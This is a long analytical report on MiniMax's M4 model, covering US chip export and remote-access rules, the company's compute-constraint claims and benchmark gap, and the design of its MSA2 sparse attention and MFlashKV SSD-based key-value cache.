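If aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, the threshold is equal to about 200 GB300 processors or 760 H200s. MiniMax's reinforcement learning run for M1 used 512 H800s, with an aggregate TPP of about 8.1 million. That would have been below the threshold if no other Chinese company were using the same data centre. A cluster of 10,000 H200s would have about 13 times the threshold TPP.

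Two hundred GB300s could serve M4 to many users, since ten can hold its weights in FP8, but they would be far too few to pre-train it in a reasonable time. Training takes about six operations per active weight for each token, so if MiniMax used 29.2 trillion tokens, as it did for M2, pre-training M4 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. At a third of their peak FP8 speed, 200 GB300s would need about 13 months to do this.

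MiniMax might try to rent 150 chips in each of several places. That wouldn't help much with pre-training, but it could work for rollouts, which exchange little data with the chips that update the weights. But BIS counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. BIS might well decide that sites producing rollouts for the same training run are linked.

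The threshold also seems to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. If the threshold does apply to these customers together, MiniMax could lose access because another customer used more computing, even if MiniMax's own use stayed the same.

The rule can apply to chips that have already left the United States, because changing what a chip is used for can count as a transfer. A data centre in Thailand that bought its chips for local customers would need a licence before giving Chinese companies more than the permitted amount. Data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An investor newsletter gives the deadline as 17 February 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*).

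BIS also introduced a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. It considers chips sent to these countries more likely than normal to be passed on to a forbidden buyer. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). A US cloud company can therefore avoid this licence when putting GB300s in Malaysia, but it still needs a licence to rent more than the permitted amount to MiniMax.

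The remote-access rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. This exemption could help ByteDance or Alibaba, but it doesn't cover a general-purpose language model like M4. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule's text says it aims to prevent companies from using US chips "to train advanced SI models". But the requirement Morrison Foerster describes covers significant computing power in general, so it appears to include inference for M4's customers as well.

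This rule may not cover data centres inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, and US rules define an in-country transfer as one within a foreign country. On that reading, a US data centre could rent its chips to MiniMax without a licence under this rule, although Stan describes the rule as applying to data centres anywhere. Relying on US data centres for its main model would still be risky for a Chinese company, because the US government could close the gap at short notice.

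The rule may change. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access deals "contestable". China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### Is it legal under US rules to use the 950DT?

On 13 May 2025, BIS said in guidance that using some Chinese AI chips could itself break US law. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, which forbids people to buy, sell, use or service an item covered by US export rules if they know that somebody broke those rules in making or supplying it.

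BIS reasoned that any Chinese chip above the accelerator thresholds was probably designed with US software or made with US equipment, so its manufacturer would have needed a US licence to make it. If the manufacturer had no licence, making the chip was illegal, and so was using it. BIS listed Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, and made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it.

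The first version of BIS's announcement warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon replaced this with a milder warning about the risks of using Chinese chips, but its underlying argument stayed the same.

Huawei announced the 950DT's specifications four months later, so the chip could not have been on the original list. But the list was only illustrative, and the 950DT's TPP of about 8,000 is well above the 4,800 threshold. The same argument would apply to it unless Huawei had a US licence or made the chip without US technology. It would also apply to T-Head's M890 if that chip is above the threshold.

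The 2026 rules don't make clear how actively BIS intends to apply the guidance. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That preserves the legal basis for the guidance.

The practical risk for MiniMax in China is limited, because US officials can't inspect its data centres or seize its chips there. They could still penalise the company or restrict its access to US products, and MiniMax has announced that it uses the 950DT. Complying with the US guidance could also be risky, because China's Commerce Ministry warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped carry it out might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions.

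Outside China, the guidance is a stronger deterrent. A cloud company in Malaysia that wanted to offer M4 on Huawei supernodes would probably also buy Nvidia chips and have US customers, and it would risk losing both. The guidance could therefore keep the Chinese-chip version of M4 mostly inside China even after MiniMax releases the weights.

### Chip controls in the annual defence bill

Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill as of 3 December 2026, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Lawmakers often attach other measures to this bill because Congress passes it every year.

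In 2025, the Senate's version of the defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced accelerators to US customers before selling them to China. Negotiators left it out of the final law that December. BIS's conditions for the H200 have a similar purpose, but BIS can change its own rules far more easily than Congress can change a law.

The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology, so BIS could regulate chip rental directly instead of through rules on the movement and use of the chips. That authority would weaken the legal objections to the November rule and could close the apparent gap for data centres inside the United States.

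A law blocking H200 sales would have little effect on MiniMax while Nvidia isn't shipping the chip. Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would affect the company more, because they would reduce the supply of the Chinese chips it now depends on.

### Where MiniMax can still get computing power

MiniMax can keep using any Nvidia chips it acquired lawfully, such as H800s bought before the 2023 rule. It can also rent lawfully imported chips from Chinese cloud companies, subject to the conditions of their licences. It put the rental cost of computing for M1's reinforcement learning run at about $535,000. But these older chips will wear out, and they are less suitable for M4's rollouts because they lack FP4 arithmetic.

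Huawei and T-Head are the main options for new capacity inside China. Their chips suit inference and rollouts better than pre-training, and pre-training is also the hardest work to do abroad within the new threshold. The controls therefore constrain MiniMax most in pre-training M4's successor. M4's own pre-training was largely complete more than a month before the remote-access rule took effect.

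Releasing M4's weights would be another way to serve customers outside China. A US or European company could run the model on its own GB300s and sell access to it. That company wouldn't normally be supplying computing power to MiniMax, so the limit of 12 million TPP shouldn't apply, though a court or BIS might decide otherwise if the company was really running M4 on MiniMax's behalf. MiniMax would need a licence agreement to earn anything from the service.

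## What does MiniMax mean when it says M4 was built under compute constraints?

MiniMax means that it had too few accelerators, with too little high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on them, to develop M4 as fully as it wanted. The claim is believable because US rules on selling and renting chips limit what any Chinese developer can get. It's less clear that the shortage explains why M4 trails the best closed models, and MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, has named other causes.

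The phrase appears in the titles of both documents that MiniMax published with the model: the launch post, *The Intelligence Frontier Under Compute Constraints*, and the technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*. In the launch post, MiniMax writes that "persistent compute constraints" make very large models especially difficult to train. MiniMax also cites the shortage of HBM in China, which kept the company from fully using the compute it had.

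MiniMax's explanation of these shortages in the launch post does not name US export controls. When introducing the technical report, Leiphone writes that access to advanced computing power and HBM is restricted, but does not say by whom.

A company can also be short of chips because they are expensive. Caixin reported in August that MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $117 million. At an assumed $30,000 each, 10,000 of Nvidia's H200s would cost $300 million, about two and a half times that revenue. MiniMax's finances have been improving, and Caixin put its annualised recurring revenue at $800 million by August, but M4's design began last year. The company doesn't separate the chips it couldn't legally buy from those it couldn't afford when it describes its constraints.

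MiniMax is short of chips by the standards of the leading US companies, but perhaps not by Chinese standards. Yan said on 6 December that the company had become one of China's leading operators of computing assets (Chen, 2026, *直击MiniMax伙伴日*, Securities Times).

### Three design principles

MiniMax's first principle for M4 was that the model should run efficiently on different families of chips, so that the company could use all its available compute. Yi Wan (2026) reports in *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%* that Yan said MiniMax can now run different specialist models on different kinds of chip.

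The second principle was to push each kind of chip to its limit by designing the model and software around the hardware. Raising a cluster from 20% to 40% of its peak speed gains the company as much as buying a second cluster. MiniMax cites its chips hitting their power limits as evidence that it succeeded, but a chip can draw full power while doing redundant work. The percentage of peak speed that went into useful calculations would be better evidence.

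MiniMax's third principle was that efficient inference matters as much as efficient training, because reinforcement learning (RL) and evaluation take 30–40% of its R&D compute. That share doesn't quite support "as much". If it were 35% and all of it were inference, doubling inference efficiency would free 17.5% of the R&D compute, while doubling the efficiency of everything else would free 32.5%. But MiniMax also needs inference to serve its customers, and it expects RL to take a larger share in future.

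### How much compute went into reinforcement learning?

MiniMax spent the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute on RL, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations if M4 was pre-trained on as much text as M2. The 30–40% above is a share of the total budget, and it includes evaluation as well as RL. If that budget covered only M4's pre-training, RL and evaluation, then evaluation would have used 23–47% as much compute as pre-training, more than the 20% spent on RL. The 30–40% figure probably covers the company's research as a whole, including trial runs of RL and work on other models.

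MiniMax also used some of its compute to improve M4 with early versions of the model. According to Ifeng Tech, these versions helped build training data, refine the RL, optimise the infrastructure and monitor training. MiniMax said this kind of work took about 15% of its total compute for post-training R&D.

Yan wants to raise RL's share of compute from 20% to 50% for the next model, but it's unclear what the 50% is a share of. The Paper's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026) gives the current figure as 20% of pre-training compute, as MiniMax does. By that measure, RL compute would grow 2.5 times if pre-training stayed the same size. Chen instead quotes Yan as saying that RL used 20% of "our entire" compute and that the next version would use half of the total. If the total means pre-training plus RL, RL would need as much compute as pre-training.

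The difference affects how many chips MiniMax needs. The first plan multiplies M4's RL compute by 2.5 and the second by 5, before any increase in model size.

### Why Yan gave M4 50 out of 100

At the partner day on 6 December, Yan called M4 probably the best model in China but said it scored only 50 out of 100 inside the company. Chi and Xu report that he attributed the score to limited computing power, which he said had been the biggest constraint in building the model.

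Other reporters at the event described a somewhat different emphasis. The Paper reported that M4 got 50 because it was only a small starting point for further progress. Chen links the score partly to the amount of RL. These explanations are compatible if MiniMax would have done more RL with more chips. The blogger 橘AI's review, *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧* (2026), relays MiniMax's finding that the benefits of RL had not yet levelled off, so the company had a reason to continue.

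MiniMax could also have continued RL on the same chips and launched later. RL took up most of the two months before the launch. At the same pace, RL equal to 50% of pre-training compute would have taken about five months. Because it was short of chips, MiniMax had to choose between a weaker model in December and a stronger one in spring, by which time its competitors would have released new models too.

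### What does the 55-fold gain measure?

Yan also said that M4's "overall efficiency" had risen 55-fold in two months, according to Chi and Xu. They don't report what he was measuring, and The Paper, Chen and Ifeng Tech leave the figure out of their accounts of the talk. The figure could refer to the speed of the model on one chip, the cost of serving a user, the output of the RL system, or some combination.

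Chi and Xu attribute the gain to a redesign in which only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculations and solid-state drives take part in them. The 0.2% is easier to trace, since Leiphone reports that M4's attention mechanism uses 2,048 earlier tokens at a time, which is 0.2% of its maximum context of one million. In a conversation of 200,000 tokens, it would be 1%. These percentages describe how much of the earlier text the model uses, so the 0.2% doesn't mean that M4 does 0.2% of the usual work.

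Changes to attention probably can't account for a 55-fold gain by themselves. In MiniMax's tests, the new mechanism is 8 times as fast as the old one at decoding and 4.48 times as fast at prefill. National Business Daily reports that these tests measured the attention kernels. Attention is only part of the work of producing a token, so making it 8 times as fast makes the whole process less than 8 times as fast. Storing conversations on drives could add a good deal more, since each chip can then serve more users at once.

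The 55-fold gain may depend most on its starting point. Two months before the talk, the first 950DTs were only just due to arrive, so MiniMax's software for them would have been at an early stage. The first working version of a model on a new chip is often very slow. A 55-fold gain over such a version would be good engineering, but it would be little evidence of how M4 compares with other models. This is only a plausible reading of Yan's remark.

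Most of M4's training compute went into pre-training, which was largely finished before the two months began, so the figure can't mean that MiniMax needed 55 times less compute to train the model.

### Does a lack of compute explain M4's benchmark gap?

M4 scores 33.0 on the coding benchmark FrontierCode-AA 2.0, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 48.8. The gap is wider on SWE-Marathon, a software-engineering benchmark, where M4 scores 44.0 and Fable scores 73.3.

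M4 does much better against models that anyone can download. Caixin reports that it came first among Chinese open models on 27 of the 30 scores that MiniMax published, while trailing the top closed models from abroad. 橘AI writes that M4 scored 47 on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which put it in 12th place. All 11 models above it are closed, and it shares first place among open models with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot. (M4 counts as open in these rankings, although MiniMax hasn't released the weights yet.)

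The tie with Kimi mildly supports MiniMax's explanation. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, has different staff, data and methods but faces the same export controls. If MiniMax's main problem were its own staff or methods, another Chinese developer might have done clearly better.

However, Chinese developers share other problems. Leiphone and 橘AI both write that distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one, has become harder for Chinese companies. Losing access to the best models' output would hold back both MiniMax and Moonshot, however many chips they had.

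Yan's account of the past year emphasises organisation. MiniMax's previous flagship, M3, fell short of expectations, and he blamed this on having only one department working on language models. The company then reorganised so that everyone worked on the same goal for five months. Ifeng Tech reports that MiniMax also faced an immature architecture, incomplete systems and a need for more high-quality data. If fixing these problems helped M4 as much as Yan suggests, a lack of compute was only one of the things that held M3 back, and some of the same problems may still affect M4.

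Yan was also asked about the wider complaint that Chinese models had not improved fast enough. According to The Paper, he gave two main reasons, that the base models were too small and that RL could be done better. The first reason is partly about compute, since bigger models need more chips, and the second is at least partly about skill.

According to 橘AI, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wrote that outsiders overestimate the compute needed for frontier models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

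If M4 used as much text as M2, its pre-training and RL together took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Most of this year's Claude models took at most 10²⁶, about seven times that estimate, and may have taken much less. Fable 5.2 could be one of the exceptions that took more than 10²⁶.

橘AI concludes that compute is very scarce in China but that this scarcity is not an absolute barrier to reaching the frontier. That seems right, though companies need compute for more than the training run of a finished model. A company with more chips can try more ideas before it commits to one, generate more training data, and run more copies of its own models as research assistants. 橘AI attributes the falling compute needs of frontier models to this last use, which makes AI research more productive. An advantage in method or data can therefore come from compute that a company used earlier.

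MiniMax could test its explanation by publishing M4's scores after different amounts of RL. If the scores were still rising steadily when training stopped, more compute would probably have closed some of the gap. The next model will provide weaker evidence, because MiniMax is likely to change its data and architecture when it increases RL.

### Why the explanation suits a listed company

Caixin reported that investors had been worrying that Chinese developers couldn't get enough chips. MiniMax's account addresses that worry by presenting the company as able to compete using the chips it can get. It also suggests that M4's weaknesses are temporary and that spending more on compute would produce a better model. Chen reports that MiniMax hopes to expand its infrastructure with partners, and Yan said that a stronger version of M4 was coming soon.

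MiniMax's shares began rising before it published any of this. They rose 19% on 3 December on hopes of a new model, set off by a social media post, according to headlines on Now Finance, the Hong Kong site that carried the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨MiniMax推新模型M4 算力約束下充分利用國產晶片*. MiniMax launched M4 that evening. The next day its shares rose by as much as 48%, according to Caixin, and were up more than 34% late in the morning, according to China Fund News.

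MiniMax's shares rose by as much as 18% on Monday 7 December, and Yi Wan reports that the company was then worth about HK$61.8 billion. MiniMax also joined the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index that day. Funds that track an index have to buy a new member around the time it joins, regardless of its latest model, so their buying may have contributed to the gains on both 4 and 7 December.

The price is weak evidence of what investors thought of the compute explanation, because they were reacting to a strong, cheap model as well as to the news about Chinese chips. MiniMax would benefit from blaming a compute shortage for M4's weaknesses even if it wasn't the main cause, so the company's statements alone can't establish how much the shortage mattered.

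## How does M4 manage with less high-bandwidth memory?

M4 stores much less data per token than MiniMax's earlier design, and it keeps most of that data on solid-state drives (SSDs) instead of in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A conversation of one million tokens produces about 20 GB of data, and by the estimate below, only a little over 2 GB of it has to stay in HBM. M4 does this with its attention mechanism, MSA2, and its storage system, MFlashKV.

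### What ordinary attention costs

In each layer, a model computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token, called the query, key and value. To process token i, it compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far. It then averages the values v, giving more weight to the tokens whose keys matched best:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j, oᵢ is the output, and d is the length of each vector. Both sums run over all tokens up to and including i. The product qᵢ·kⱼ is large when the query and key match, and the exponentials turn these products into positive weights that add up to one. A layer does this many times in parallel, with a different query for each query head.

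For a text of N tokens, ordinary attention with H query heads and vectors of d numbers takes about 2HdN² operations per layer. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the operations, because there are twice as many queries and each is compared with twice as many keys. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative on a model with 41 layers, 64 query heads and vectors of 128 numbers. In that model, ordinary attention would take about 1.3 trillion operations for the last token of a million-token text, over 100 times as many as the rest of the model takes for that token.

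### The earlier design, MSA

Lai and colleagues' alternative, MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), makes the model attend to only a small part of the text. MiniMax first used MSA in M3, and M4 uses a revised version, MSA2.

MSA divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small component called the index branch compares a short index query with an index key for each earlier token, and gives each block the score of its best-matching token. It picks the 16 blocks with the highest scores, always including the block that contains the current token. The main branch then computes ordinary attention over the tokens in those blocks, of which there are at most 2,048:

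oᵢ = Σⱼ∈Sᵢ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The only change is that the sums here and in the formula for the weights now run over the chosen set Sᵢ. Tokens outside Sᵢ contribute nothing to this layer's output.

At one million tokens, Lai and colleagues calculate that MSA needs 28.4 times fewer attention operations than ordinary attention. Their formula for MSA's cost is

G·d_idx·N² + 4HdN × 2,048,

where G is the number of groups of query heads that share keys and values (four in the test model) and d_idx is the length of an index vector. The first term is the index branch and the second is the main branch. If index vectors have 128 numbers, the formula gives exactly 28.4, and the index branch accounts for 89% of the operations that remain. MSA therefore still has a cost that grows with the square of the length. It just makes that cost 32 times smaller, so the saving can never exceed 32 times, however long the text.

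The measured speedups on Nvidia's H800 were smaller, 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode, because ranking blocks and fetching data scattered across memory also take time. MiniMax reports that M3 as a whole uses a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at a context length of one million tokens.

MSA reduces how much of the KV cache the chip reads, but the cache takes up as much memory as before because the model might need any block later, so all of them have to be kept. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this a capacity wall in *HiSparse*. Their server for another sparse model, GLM-5.1, ran out of HBM at about 60 simultaneous requests of up to 40,000 tokens, although its chips had spare computing capacity.

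### What changed in MSA2

The table compares the MSA test model with M4, using the account of M4's technical report in *MiniMax M4 출시*.

| | MSA (test model) | MSA2 (M4) |
|---|---|---|
| Query heads | 64 | 128 |
| Key and value numbers stored per token, per layer | 1,024 | 256 |
| Block size | 128 tokens | 16 tokens |
| Blocks chosen | 16 for each of 4 groups of heads | 128, for all heads |
| Index query heads | 4 | 16 |
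| Index keys | one per token | one per 4 tokens |
| When the model chooses blocks | in the same layer | two layers earlier |

All 128 query heads in an M4 layer share one stored vector of 256 numbers for each token, which serves as both key and value. In the MSA test model, each of four groups had its own key and value of 128 numbers each, for a total of 1,024 numbers per token. The reduction from 1,024 to 256 accounts for the fourfold saving.

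Using one vector as both key and value causes a problem with word order. M4 records a token's position by rotating 64 of the vector's 256 numbers by an angle that depends on the position. This helps when comparing keys with queries, but it would distort the values, so MiniMax uses only the other 192 numbers as the value. M4 could instead rotate the numbers back afterwards, but that adds rounding errors in 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

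M4 uses **smaller blocks** than MSA. It still attends to 2,048 tokens at a time, but in 128 blocks of 16 tokens rather than 16 blocks of 128. Suppose a function name appears in 60 widely separated places in the programmer's repository. A group of heads in MSA could reach at most 16 of them, while M4 could reach all 60 and have 68 blocks left.

Smaller blocks take longer to rank because there are more of them. When Lai and colleagues halved the block size and doubled the number chosen, ranking took 2.7 times as long on a text of about 500,000 tokens. M4's blocks are one-eighth the size of MSA's, so a million tokens contain 62,500 of them.

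M4 combines every four consecutive index keys into one, using weights it learned in training. This cuts the index branch's arithmetic and storage to a quarter. The main branch still uses the full vector for every token.

The saving allows a more thorough index. Sixteen index heads that each compare their query with 250,000 compressed keys make as many comparisons as MSA's four heads do with a million keys each.

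M4 selects each layer's blocks two layers in advance, so the chip can rank blocks and fetch data while it computes the layers in between.

### How much memory this takes

If each stored number takes one byte, a token needs 256 bytes in each of 68 layers, or about 17.4 kB, and a million tokens need 17.4 GB. At MSA's 1,024 numbers per token per layer, the same text would need about 70 GB, nearly half the HBM of an Ascend 950DT for one conversation.

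The index keys also need space. Each has 128 numbers and covers four tokens, so at 8 bits the index takes 32 bytes per token in each layer, or 2.2 GB for a million tokens. The index has to stay in HBM because M4 scans all of it in every layer each time it generates a token. For one user with a million-token context, generating 100 tokens a second requires reading about 220 GB per second, roughly 5% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. At very long contexts, the index therefore puts a much bigger load on HBM than attention itself, for which M4 reads only 36 MB of keys and values per token.

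### One token's path through MFlashKV

MFlashKV keeps the full history of keys and values on SSDs, in the same machine or elsewhere on the network. HBM holds the index, the beginning and the most recent part of the conversation, and a cache of older blocks that M4 uses often. Models attend to the beginning of a text unusually often. Lai and colleagues mention an early block that nearly every query selected.

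Suppose M4 is generating a token and has reached layer 28 of 68. It prepares for layer 30 as follows:

1. The index branch scores the earlier text and picks 128 blocks for layer 30.
2. MFlashKV checks which of these blocks are missing from HBM.
3. The accelerator requests the missing blocks from the drives and, without waiting for them, continues with its calculations for layers 28 and 29.
4. The blocks arrive in HBM. Once all of them are there, the main branch computes attention for layer 30.

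The accelerator sends the read requests itself. In most computers the central processor does this, but involving it dozens of times per token would use up much of the available time. MiniMax released MFlashKV as open source on 7 December, which removes one obstacle to running M4 elsewhere. 杨 (2026) reports in *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* that it already supports the 950DT, whose vector units can request batches of data from drives in the same machine.

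A block of 16 tokens at 256 bytes each also fills one SSD page of 4,096 bytes (4 KiB). A drive reads whole pages, so if M4 picked single tokens, 15/16 of the data in each read could be useless.

At 100 tokens a second, M4 has 10 milliseconds per token, or about 150 microseconds per layer if it generates one token at a time. Choosing the blocks two layers ahead therefore gives the drives between 150 and 300 microseconds to read them. A good SSD typically takes somewhat under 100 microseconds for a small read, so the blocks can arrive in time if the drives aren't overloaded.

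Whether the drives are overloaded depends mostly on the cache in HBM. Without the cache, M4 would have to read 128 blocks in each of 68 layers for every token, or 8,704 reads totaling 36 MB. One user at 100 tokens per second would need 3.6 GB per second. MiniMax's published speed on the 950DT implies about 16 such users per chip, who would together need 57 GB and 14 million reads per second, more than four times what one high-end drive can deliver.

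Xie and colleagues measured how often a cache avoids such reads in a different sparse model. That model tends to use mostly the same earlier tokens from one step to the next. A cache with room for twice as many tokens as the model uses per step held 87% of the tokens it needed. If M4's cache did as well, serving 16 users would take about 1.8 million reads per second, totaling about 7 GB per second, which a single high-end drive could handle.

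A cache of that size would take about 70 MB of HBM per user. With the index included, a million-token conversation would need about 2.25 GB, compared with 19.6 GB if everything stayed in HBM. The 950DT's 144 GB could then hold 64 such conversations instead of 7, before counting the model's weights.

### Does the SSD version keep up?

MiniMax's tests suggest that M4 can manage with less high-bandwidth memory (HBM). 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026) gives the SSD version's throughput as 99.3% of the all-HBM version's, with a median time of 14.2 milliseconds per token. It also reports that the SSD version's larger capacity raised output by 39%. Presumably both versions served the same number of users in the test that gave 99.3%, and the SSD version served as many as it could in the test that gave 39%.

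A 39% gain is modest if each chip can hold several times as many conversations. MiniMax may have tested shorter conversations, where the cache takes up less of the HBM. Or the chips may have reached another limit, such as arithmetic speed, before filling the freed memory.

MiniMax also claims that an all-Chinese SSD version costs about 99.4% less. This follows from the price per gigabyte, which 快科技 gives as $1.25 for SSDs, $10–34 for ordinary memory (DRAM) and $220 for HBM. A gigabyte of SSD storage therefore costs 0.57% as much as a gigabyte of HBM. 金融界's *MiniMax M4依赖组件MFlashKV开源并适配华为昇腾950DT* (2026) adds that the calculation uses average prices for November 2026.

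The saving applies only to data that moves to the drives. By the estimates above, a million-token conversation would take about $4,300 of HBM if all its data stayed there. With MFlashKV it would take about $490 of HBM and $22 of SSD space, a saving of 88%. Almost all the remaining cost is for the index, which stays in HBM. Neither total includes the accelerators, the weights or the electricity.

For a company in China, the supply of memory may matter more than its price. US rules restrict HBM, while Chinese factories make SSDs in large quantities.

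### What the kernel tests measured

The 4.48-fold and 8-fold gains in MiniMax's launch post come from tests of the main branch's attention kernels. The table gives the full results, and those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compressed sparse attention, as multiples of MSA's speed.

| | MSA2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Training, forward pass | 3.98 | 3.57 |
| Training, backward pass | 1.54 | 0.96 |
| Prefill | 4.48 | 3.26 |
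| Decode | 8.00 | 6.30 |

According to *MiniMax M4 출시*, the gains are measured in operations per second, and MiniMax tested each mechanism with its own arrangement of heads. This makes the gains look bigger than they are, because MSA2 also has to do more operations. It has more heads and longer vectors, so it does about 115,000 operations per layer for each token it consults, compared with 33,000 for MSA in Lai and colleagues' model. If MiniMax tested MSA with that model's dimensions, MSA2 does 3.5 times as many operations per token consulted.

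The decode step does 3.5 times the work at 8 times the rate, so it is about 2.3 times as fast. By the same calculation, prefill is 1.3 times as fast and the forward pass in training is 1.1 times as fast, but the backward pass takes more than twice as long. MSA2 uses much of its extra efficiency to do more computation per token, which may well make M4 a better model.

The kernel can do so many more operations per second because it does more with each byte it reads. With 128 heads sharing one vector, MSA2 does about 450 operations per byte at 8 bits, compared with 32 for the MSA test model. The 950DT can do 250 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from HBM, so MSA would leave its arithmetic units mostly idle during attention, while MSA2 can keep them busy.

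The tests also exclude the index branch and the ranking of blocks. At a context of 200,000 tokens, the main branch takes about 16 billion operations per token, the index branch 14 billion, and the model's active weights 132 billion. At one million tokens, the index branch takes 70 billion, while the main branch still takes 16 billion. The kernel accounts for about 10% of the arithmetic at 200,000 tokens and 7% at one million.

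The main branch can take up a larger share of the time than of the arithmetic. But even if it had taken a third of the time, making it 8 times as fast would make the whole model only about 1.4 times as fast.

### How DeepSeek-V4 and HiSparse save memory

DeepSeek reduced the cache by storing summaries of the text. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention layer. Compressed sparse attention merges every four tokens into one entry and attends only to the relevant entries. Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. With a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 10% of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2, and 27% of the operations per token.

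DeepSeek-V4's approach saves more space than MSA2 does. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) gives the memory use of a 43-layer DeepSeek-V4 model for 32 requests of about 65,000 tokens. That works out to roughly 7 kB per token, including the index. M4 needs nearly three times as much, partly because it has more layers.

M4's extra storage preserves more detail, because the model keeps a separate vector for every token it might have to quote exactly. The advantage of DeepSeek's heavily compressed layers is that every part of the text has at least some influence on them, whereas text that M4's index doesn't choose for a layer has no influence there.

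DeepSeek also stores part of the cache on disk, but only to reuse it when several requests begin with the same text. MFlashKV reads from the drives throughout decode.

HiSparse is closer to MFlashKV. It keeps the full cache in the server's ordinary memory and a small, fixed-size cache in HBM. It replaces the least recently used entries in the small cache as new ones are needed. Xie and colleagues increased peak throughput by up to 4.7 times with HiSparse. The model's output stays the same because HiSparse changes only where the data is stored, and attention runs only once the data it needs is available. MFlashKV should also leave the output unchanged.

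HiSparse works with several existing sparse models without retraining, whereas MFlashKV depends on features that MiniMax built into M4, such as choosing blocks two layers ahead. HiSparse can fetch data in advance only for models in which several layers share one selection, and for those it hides about half of the remaining delay.

M4's small cache also reduces its need for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). GLM-5.1 stores about 100 kB per token, so without a cache in HBM it would have to fetch 200 MB for each token it generates, compared with 36 MB for M4. This makes it more practical for M4 to use SSDs, which are slower than ordinary memory but cost an eighth as much or less. M4's cache was already compact, so there was less HBM to free, which may explain why MiniMax gained 39% while Xie and colleagues gained up to 370%.

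### Late reads

Attention can't start until every chosen block has arrived, so one slow read delays the whole token. Even with 87% of blocks already in HBM, M4 would need about 1,100 reads per token. If one read in 10,000 arrived late, 11% of tokens would be late for a single user. If a chip processed 16 users together, they would all wait for the slowest read, and 84% of steps would be late.

MiniMax's median of 14.2 milliseconds, about the same as with HBM alone, suggests that late reads are much rarer than that or cause only short delays. But a median doesn't measure the slowest few percent of tokens. Drives tend to be slowest when handling many reads and writes at once, so the slowest tokens under heavy load would be a better test.

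Caching also works less well when a conversation changes topic. If the programmer asks about a part of the repository that M4 hasn't used for an hour, most of the blocks it needs will be on the drives. The first tokens of that answer could be slow to arrive even if the average speed is good.

### Wear on the drives

Writing gradually wears out an SSD's memory cells, while reading does much less damage. MFlashKV writes each token's data once and may read it thousands of times, so it causes fairly little wear.

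The amount of data written can still be large. The programmer's 200,000-token repository produces 3.5 GB of keys and values, and a system that prefilled 10,000 new tokens a second all day would write about 15 TB. Many data-centre drives are rated for one full write per day for five years, so a 7.68 TB drive would wear out in about two and a half years. An operator could spread the writes over two drives or buy a more durable type. At $1.25 per gigabyte, neither would add much to the cost of an accelerator.

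Agents often resend the same long history with each request. If the cache for that history is still on the drives, M4 doesn't have to write it again.

### Text that the index misses

A more serious risk is that the index branch fails to select a passage that matters. Faster drives wouldn't help, because M4 would never retrieve that passage.

Lai and colleagues tested this by comparing MSA with ordinary attention in models with 109 billion parameters, trained on up to three trillion tokens. Results on short tasks were about equal. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, a model trained with MSA from the start scored 67.2 and the ordinary model scored 67.0.

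The long-text test used a model that was trained with ordinary attention, then converted to MSA and trained further. At about 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 72.12 on the RULER benchmark, compared with 72.00 for ordinary attention, and 45.93 on HELMET, compared with 46.53. It scored 2.2 points higher than ordinary attention on finding several specific facts hidden in a text, but 1.35 points lower on finding the most common words and 2.1 points lower on ranking and using retrieved documents.

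These differences are small and go in both directions, so some may be chance. But the pattern is plausible, because finding a fact in one place takes only one well-chosen block, while counting words or comparing many documents requires evidence from the whole text. If the programmer asks which functions in the repository are never called, M4 has to check the whole repository, but each layer can attend to only 2,048 tokens at a time. M4 can partly make up for this because different layers select different blocks and the selection is repeated for each token it writes.

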